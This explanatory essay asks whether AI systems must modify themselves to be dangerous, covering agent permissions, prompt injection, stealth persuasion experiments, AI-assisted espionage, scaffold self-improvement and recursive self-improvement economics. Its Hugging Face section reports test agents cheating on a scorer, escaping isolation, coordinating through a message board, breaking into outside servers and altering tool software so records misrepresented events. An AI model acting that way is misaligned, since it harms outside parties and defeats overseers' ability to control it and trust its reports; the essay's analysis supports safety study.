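Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared the company's Beam model with another company's model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without AI, and two models that both helped a great deal would also have produced about equal results.

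Even a large uplift would increase the danger by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This may be partly because few novices want to cause an outbreak, and skilled people could already do so without AI.

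### Giving it access

An agent connected to its user's accounts can send messages, and with a saved payment card it can buy things. To connect an email account, the user typically signs in and approves the link. The email service then gives the scaffold a digital pass, which may allow it to read messages, send them or both. When the model generates a request to send a message, the scaffold submits the request with the pass, and the service sends the message under the user's name.

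When a user gives an agent access to their email and bank account, the model becomes no more skilled, but it can use the user's identity and money. Colleagues think its messages come from the user, and the bank treats its payments as the user's own. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so a user who only wants help with newsletters may also be giving the agent a way into their other accounts without realising it.

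The harm a mistake can do depends largely on the permissions people give an AI system. An assistant might mistake a fraudulent invoice for a real one. If it can only prepare payments for approval, the user has a chance to notice. If it can spend up to £50 without asking, the user might lose £50, and if it controls a company's main account, the company could lose everything in it. The model is equally capable in each case. OpenAI's Operator needed a means of paying, but no unusual skill, to make the purchase its user had not approved.

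Other people can also exploit an agent's access by hiding instructions in a web page or an email. If the agent follows the instructions, the attacker can use accounts they could not have entered themselves. A weaker model may be more dangerous here because it is easier to fool.

### Is power more important than capability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general argument on this difference between ability and access in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that focusing on intelligence is a mistake. They call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery concepts" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

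In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) uses Stalin as an example of why the two differ. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Most of what Stalin could do depended on other people carrying out his orders.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. People therefore have many opportunities to intervene between the arrival of a new capability and its effects. Many of the limits on a system's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean harmless or unimportant.

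They therefore favour safeguards around the model. For example, they would rely on filters to catch fraudulent emails, because any restriction strong enough to stop a model from writing them would also block legitimate uses. They also recommend monitoring systems in use and giving each one only the access its job requires.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, self-modification is neither necessary nor sufficient to make an AI system dangerous. People could give a limited system enough access to do great harm, and a system that had improved itself would still lack any access people withheld.

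AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that people won't withhold much from AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work because people worry about safety. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replies that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, often without their institutions' involvement. It also points to Grok, a chatbot on the social network X. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after an untested update, but X soon restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

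Narayanan and Kapoor respond that such figures exaggerate how much people rely on AI. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. This is a good point about the economy, where typical use matters most, but it is less reassuring about disasters, because a few reckless or malicious users could cause one.

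A deeper objection is that capable systems could gain power that nobody gave them. A system that can exploit software flaws might break into accounts its operators had not let it use, and a persuasive one might talk someone into granting it access. AI Futures Project accepts that permissions and monitoring can help control systems of roughly human ability, but doubts they would work on much more capable ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also rejects the view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

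The strength of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on what enforces the limit. If a system needs a person to unlock a cupboard or build a machine, better software won't remove the need. But software enforces many permissions, and Mythos Preview's exploits show that a model can already break some software defences. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

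### Acting on its advice

A system without any accounts or equipment can still affect the world if people do what it suggests. One fear is that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to change what millions of users believe. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited American voters to use it (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

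After 3,160 people had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group kept the normal chatbot. The second had a chatbot that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

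Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on the researchers' five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49. In standard deviations, which measure how widely people's views vary, the changes were 0.034 (95% interval −0.000 to 0.069) and 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412). In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion would have changed the result by 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by 21.

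The main obstacle to stealth persuasion was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the stealth group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of the group still never had such a conversation. This explains only part of the difference between stealth persuasion and open conversation. If stealth persuasion affected only the 60% who saw it, the average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject.

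The comparison also favoured the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported an earlier experiment in which between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the same share remained here, the effect of 0.36 would fall to between 0.13 and 0.15, which is still about four times the effect of eight weeks of stealth.

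A company could make its chatbot raise the subject more often, but people would be more likely to notice. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and this quickly became public. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that use openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have such conversations.

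This conclusion is less comforting about advice that people ask for. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote on a proposal has already started the conversation, so the larger effect may be the better guide. Also, the experiment measured opinions, which can be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the conversations that changed opinions most did not reliably lead the most people to sign.

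## What have systems done in the real world without modifying themselves?

Experiments usually change one thing at a time, such as the tools or the token budget, but in a real attack the model, its scaffold, its budget and the people around it all contribute at once. Companies have published detailed accounts of two such attacks. In the 2025 attack, people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In the July 2026 attack, AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

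### People using Claude for espionage

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

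Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as looking for weaknesses, exploiting them and sorting through the stolen data. It says the operators stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

These figures measure effort, which is a poor guide to who made the attacks possible. The operators chose the targets, built the scaffold that directed Claude and deceived it about the purpose of the work. Claude would not have attacked anyone without them, but state-backed professional hackers could probably have carried out some of the same attacks more slowly without Claude.

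Claude learned to program through Anthropic's training. The tools were mostly standard security programs, and the group's own software mainly connected them to Claude. Inference compute let Claude work quickly and on several targets at once. Claude also kept written records, so a campaign could resume days later. None of this required Claude to modify itself. The group used Claude through accounts that Anthropic could close, and Anthropic kept control of the weights.

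Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts had doubts about the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told CyberScoop that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" and that the report left out the technical traces an attack leaves behind. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these traces, other organisations can't tell whether the same hackers have attacked them too. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports disagreement about how autonomous the operation was. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt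 over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get things from these models that nobody else could.

These are good reasons not to rely on the 80–90% figure, which outsiders can't check. But if Beaumont is right that the techniques were ordinary, self-modification looks less necessary, because a system can do harm just by applying familiar methods to many targets.

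### Agents breaking into Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, the collection of 898 software vulnerabilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and an unreleased research model of similar size. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents exploited flaws in a shared service that supplied software packages, turned it into a message board, and used it to reach the internet.

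Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. According to OpenAI, they went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator-level control in several others in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran the research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

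The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they inferred from a public paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they found those answers. Most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were found, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

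### What made the break-in possible

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later discovered that the training had also rewarded some cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one training run.

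Agents had also begun leaving each other messages during training in May. Rebuilding the shared service in early July erased the messages, but agents created a new message board within about a day of the tests restarting. OpenAI thinks training had probably made the idea more obvious to them. If so, the habit was in the weights, and erasing the messages could not have solved the problem.

The agents' behaviour therefore helped shape the weights of later versions. This is still training, not self-modification, although nobody at OpenAI intended the result.

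The agents could run commands and install software in their test environment, and they turned the message board into a shared memory. One agent with an impossible task gave its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent assigned work to many others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test so that the rest could learn from the results. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time to work.

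A different scaffold might have prevented the attack. OpenAI later tested how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the scaffold and standing instructions from its commercial products could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. The tests were preliminary and OpenAI has an interest in the result, but they suggest that a scaffold can greatly change what a model tends to do without changing its weights.

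Inference compute gave the agents time to look for forbidden routes. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some ran for days, and OpenAI gave some far more reasoning than its customers can use. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. Task difficulty mattered too. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

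People had chosen those tasks and budgets. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and switched off the filters it uses in its products, so that the test would show their full ability. OpenAI also had software for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after learning what to look for.

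Staff also missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. Someone outside OpenAI had left working passwords for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset, where an agent found them.

Nobody had given the agents access to Hugging Face's systems, so withholding access did not protect the company. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used an open model on the company's own computers instead.

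### Did the agents modify themselves?

Some of these systems did modify themselves in a minor way. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had altered the software that carried out their tool calls, so that the record did not match what had happened. That software is part of the scaffold, so altering it counts as self-modification even in the narrow sense. The investigators found only small tests of a way to fool the scorer, which did not make the agents better at hacking, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

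Neither OpenAI nor the investigators describe any agent changing its own weights. The agents broke into Hugging Face using skills from training, a lot of computing power, and what they learned from one another. The damage was limited, but the same abilities could cause severe harm if agents used them against a hospital or a power company.

A further incident, on 19 July, shows how one model can gain abilities from another without modifying itself. Agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service. They used these to regain administrator access, then took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Training had given the new model the skill to recognise and use what it found, and its environment gave it access to the shared service. The files probably also saved it much of the computing the earlier agents had needed.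 People contributed by leaving the files where the agents could read them. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

### Was the attack foreseeable?

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that the models' ability to carry out the attack should not have surprised anyone. AISI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network. The security company Irregular had reported that the same model found new vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices during one of its tests. Many of the attacks in these and other tests combined several flaws, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Epoch AI accepts that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

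Epoch AI made this argument after the event, but it is still a strong argument about the agents' technical skills. It is weaker on whether anyone could have foreseen that the agents would choose to attack an outside company. The closest warning was a case AISI had reported, in which a model was accidentally given an impossible hacking challenge and tried to get into the testing system itself.

Epoch AI also wrote before the public knew how much the agents had cooperated. OpenAI first disclosed the message board on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). People could have inferred from high scores on hacking benchmarks that one agent might break into a company, but not that hundreds would organise themselves to do it. Evaluators who test agents one at a time may therefore underestimate what a large group could do, particularly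 if the agents can find a way to communicate.

### The limits of evidence from incidents

A single well-documented attack can show that such attacks are possible, but a few can't show how common they are. These cases are also unlikely to be typical. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and no developer is watching when a hacker runs an open model on private computers. Even Hugging Face, with more than 17,000 recorded events to study, could not identify the model until OpenAI came forward. The public also hears more about successful attacks than failed ones, which may make AI systems look more reliable than they are.

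The companies involved also control much of the evidence. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removals. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the records because there were so many. They found that the model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' view of events.

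Early accounts can be wrong too. Anthropic first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. OpenAI first said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

These incidents also don't show how much each factor contributed, because there is nothing to compare them with. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the espionage group would have broken into without Claude. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the research model, but that would be good evidence about its training only if OpenAI had run both models equally often and with similar budgets. A better test would repeat the ExploitGym runs on a securely isolated network, separately changing the model, the budget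 and the agents' ability to communicate.

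## Where does self-improvement begin, and what does it add?

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models carried out these attacks, increasingly use AI to build their next models. Researchers have also built agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. Whether such systems improve themselves depends on what changes and who decides to change it.

### Three borderline cases

A model can write data for its own training. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem 30% of the time. Its developer asks for ten attempts at each problem, and a program checks the answers. At least one attempt is right 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The developer then fine-tunes the model on the correct attempts, which makes similar solutions more likely.

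The model wrote all the training text, and its own weights change. But the developer chose the problems, the check that filters out wrong solutions, and when to train, so this is training and not self-modification. Much of the improvement comes from the check, because without it the model would train on seven wrong solutions for every three right ones.

An agent that rewrites its scaffold modifies itself in the narrow sense and decides what to edit. In the systems built so far, however, people have chosen the test that determines which edits are kept.

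When an AI helps build the next model, the AI's own weights and program don't change, and the result is a separate model. People at the company set the goals and approve the training run. If anything improves itself, it is the company, with its staff and models working together. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) includes self-improving organisations among the possible forms of self-improvement.

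### An agent that rewrites its scaffold

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove that a change will help a real agent. A new testing tool, for example, might help one model and hinder another, and the only practical way to find out is to try it.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, tested changes to a program instead of proving that they would help. It began with a short program, the improver, which prompted a language model for better versions of another program and kept the one that scored highest. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. Over several rounds, it got better with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

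Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the same idea to programming agents. Their system works as follows:

1. Start an archive with one simple agent, which consists of a model with fixed weights, a command line and a tool for editing files.
2. Pick an agent from the archive to be the parent.
3. Have the parent read the records of its own test results and propose one new feature.
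4. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its code. This copy is the child.
5. Test the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. If the child runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise discard it.
7. Go back to step 2.

Step 2 favours agents with high scores and few children. Suppose one agent scores 40% and has three children, and another scores 30% and has none. If the chance of selection were proportional to the score divided by one more than the number of children, the second agent would be three times as likely to be picked (30/1 compared with 40/4). The system keeps weaker agents because a change that looks useless now may become useful after a later one.

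The researchers ran 80 rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one, and on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and ways to manage long inputs. The system did worse without the archive and, separately, when the original agent made all the changes.

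These gains are less dramatic than they look, partly because Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple agent. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on software tasks with human-designed scaffolds, so the system had roughly caught up with the engineers who design them. Picking the best of many agents by their test scores also favours lucky ones, but luck can't explain all of the gains, because the new features also helped with other models and tests.

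It is also unclear whose self improved on Polyglot. Claude made the edits, but OpenAI's o3-mini used the resulting scaffold to do the tasks.

The system could not change the rules for choosing which agents to modify and which new versions to keep. It also did not retrain its model, which Zhang and colleagues left for future work because of the computing required. They assumed that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself. This is reasonable when the task is programming, but an agent that got better at reviewing contracts, for example, would be no better at editing its own code.

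*Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up, tries to remove this limit by putting the part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements into one program and letting the agent edit both. For example, an agent might start recording which kinds of change had worked and use that record to choose the next one. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in more than one field. Ren and colleagues describe two other recent designs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

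Rewriting a scaffold can also improve a dangerous skill. In CyberEvolver's hacking experiments, it worked better than either notes or repeated attempts. But people can edit scaffolds too, so the agent mostly saved them work rather than doing something they couldn't.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Improving a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, and most large gains have come from new models. The best public figures on how much AI contributes to developing new models come from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives most of them. In September 2026, the company added a measure of AI-led research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

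| Measure | Result | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025 | Traced lines of production code to Claude, and counted untraceable lines as not Claude's |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Counted lines |
| Output of research staff with Mythos Preview | About 4 times what they would produce without AI | Took the median answer in a poll of 130 staff in March 2026 |
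| Speeding up a small training program | 52 times faster with Mythos Preview, compared with 3 times with Claude Opus 4 a year earlier | Had Claude rewrite, run and time the code |
| Research and development work that Claude led | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Had Claude classify a sample of tasks |

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. It also says the true gain among the people polled was probably somewhat below fourfold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program 4 times faster, so Claude is far better than people at this narrow task. But the starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and real training runs would not speed up nearly as much.

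The 26% figure comes from about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic drew from its internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One copy of Claude studied how staff and AI did each kind of work, and another rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Over 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous. The rise since February is too large to dismiss, although Claude rated its own role and outsiders can't check the ratings.

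Claude's ability to choose what to do next is harder to judge. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers chose badly a fifth of the time, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion in about 29% of all decisions.

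In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week closing 23% of the performance gap between training with weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not work as well on full-scale models.

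Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose a change to a program takes six hours to write and two to review. If Claude cuts the writing time to almost nothing, the team can finish changes almost four times as fast, but writing even faster will barely help because review still takes two hours. This is Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it as human review of code has become a bottleneck.

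Estimates of the overall effect therefore differ. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that eight times as much code implies that researchers' effective output more than doubled, if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its research was significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Kwa and Anthropic could both be right, because each researcher could produce twice as much while the company's progress speeds up by less, for example if they must all share the same chips.

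METR then examined the question with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check this judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

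### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Whether any of this is recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. In a note published by METR, the researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say that everyone uses the term to mean some feedback from models' capabilities to how models improve, but that people disagree about how much feedback is required.

| Definition | Who uses it | Has it happened? |
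|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from capabilities to improvements | Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk, the forum LessWrong | Yes |
| Feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential | Nathan Lambert of Interconnects | Not shown |
| AI that improves AI with no human help | Favaro and Clark of Anthropic | No, by Anthropic's own measure |

None of these definitions requires a system to change its own weights or program. Favaro and Clark, for example, write about a system that designs and develops its successor. Two people may therefore agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun or is years away.

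Autonomy and acceleration can also occur separately. AI could do all the research, yet progress could slow because each discovery is harder to make than the last. Progress could also keep accelerating with AI help while people remain in charge. For this reason, Whitfill and Cunningham avoid the term and ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

### When the loop fades and when it accelerates

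*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this question, starting with algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, developers can train an AI model of the same ability with half the computing power. The paper then holds the number of people and chips fixed, so that any acceleration has to come from the feedback.

Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. New ideas build on old ones, though the easiest ideas also run out. And better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

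*s* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here, a 1% rise in efficiency directly increases the amount of efficiency that researchers add each month by *s*%. It also makes AI *b*% more capable, and each 1% rise in capability increases the monthly amount by *c*%. If the total, *s* + *bc*, is below 1, the monthly additions grow by a smaller percentage than efficiency does, so the percentage growth rate falls.

For example, let *s* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5. If *c* = 0.6, the total is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the loop fades. If *c* = 2.6, the total is 0.2 + 1.3 = 1.5 and it accelerates. In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − total) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

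| Doubling | No help from AI (total 0.2) | Fading loop (total 0.5) | Accelerating loop (total 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 21 months | 17 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 36 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 63 months | 34 months | 4.2 months |

Even the fading loop makes algorithms 16 times as efficient in about seven years, compared with eleven without AI's help. The accelerating loop takes about two and a half years.

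If the accelerating column continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion, but no real system could follow that curve to the end. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new model takes at least a month to train, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date.

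Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated where AI stands. In recent years efficiency had tripled annually, as had the people and computing devoted to research. On that record, each doubling of efficiency would have to make research about twice as productive to sustain that pace without more people or chips. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, so each point would have to raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

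Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff really had become four times as productive over that period, their productivity would have grown by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). For it to have grown by 15% per point, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

The 9% figure is crude because it relies on a poll that probably overstated the gain and asked about a different model, Mythos Preview. It is also an average over a period in which AI's usefulness to researchers rose quickly, so the latest models may add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is getting stronger and could soon reach that point.

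The speed of AI progress isn't enough to tell whether that progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, for instance because research is highly productive to begin with. Progress could also become self-amplifying before anyone notices it accelerating.

### What could stop the loop?

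The most common objection is that a shortage of chips would limit experiments. Suppose AI gives a laboratory the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers, but the laboratory has only twice as many chips. Progress only doubles if every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, but it could rise much more if careful thought can replace some experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace computing. In their basic model, it largely could. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, more labour was nearly useless without more computing, and vice versa. The data can't show which model is right.

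Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. An earlier study found that algorithms had in fact improved faster for large models than for small ones. This might be unavoidable, or it might be because researchers expected more computing every year and looked for ideas that would use it.

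Some kinds of improvement have a fixed limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's computing capacity, using the chip more fully can make it at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most with this kind of work because it can easily measure the results, so self-improvement might speed up progress briefly and then stall on problems such as designing a new kind of neural network. Data could also limit progress if most past gains came from better training data, although AI can help produce that too.

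These limits look more likely to slow the loop than to stop it. Chips are the firmest limit, but companies buy more as their products earn more. In the economists' model this is a second loop, which could raise capabilities even if AI did no research. It would still depend on power supplies and public consent, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any of the limits overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

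A shortage of chips or data would also hold back models that people build without AI's help. Someone who expects such a shortage to stop self-improvement should therefore expect slower progress from ordinary training too.

### What would the loop add?

Self-improvement most clearly adds speed. Several companies plan to retest their models about every six months. By the fourth doubling in the accelerating example above, efficiency would be doubling more than once between tests, so a model that passed one test might be far out of date by the next. Governments and companies would have less time to prepare defences, and a small lead over a rival could become a very large one.

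Cunningham and colleagues expect the acceleration to come first in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. Hacking is also easy to check this way, so it could improve early, while skills that depend on laboratory work lag behind.

The loop would also make progress depend less on people. At present, a company's staff can refuse to work on a project or notice that a new model behaves strangely. If AI did all the research, people might not understand how the latest model had been built. Favaro and Clark warn that the rare cases of misaligned behaviour in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. But whoever controls the chips could still halt the process, unless the AI had taken control of them.

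It is much less clear that the loop would raise the ceiling on what AI can do. AI might make a discovery next year that people would otherwise have made in twenty years. The loop would raise the ceiling only if there are discoveries that human researchers could never make, even with ordinary AI tools, and nobody knows whether there are.

Turchin argued that AI could reach at least a "mild superintelligence" without recursion. In this account, an AI can improve at about 30 levels, including its hardware, what it has learned and its code. The returns at each level diminish, but gains at different levels may multiply. If a gain at each of the 30 levels made the system 10% better, it would end up about 17 times as good (1.1³⁰).

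The combined effect of many small gains depends heavily on whether they are independent. When Lifland and colleagues combined post-training enhancements, they guessed that each further kind of gain should count only 0.6 times as much as the one before. Thirty gains of 10% would make a system about 17 times better if they were independent, but only about 1.27 times better with that discount. Neither figure is a forecast, because independence and the discount are both guesses. The difference between them shows that multiplying gains together is weak evidence of a large improvement.

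Turchin also saw that testing would slow any self-improving system. To confirm that a chess program has become 1% better, its designer might need more than 10,000 games. Even that may be too few, because a new version that wins 50.5% of its games would have to play about 40,000 to put the result two standard errors above chance. An agent that tests each change on a few dozen tasks can recognise only large improvements, which tend to come first.

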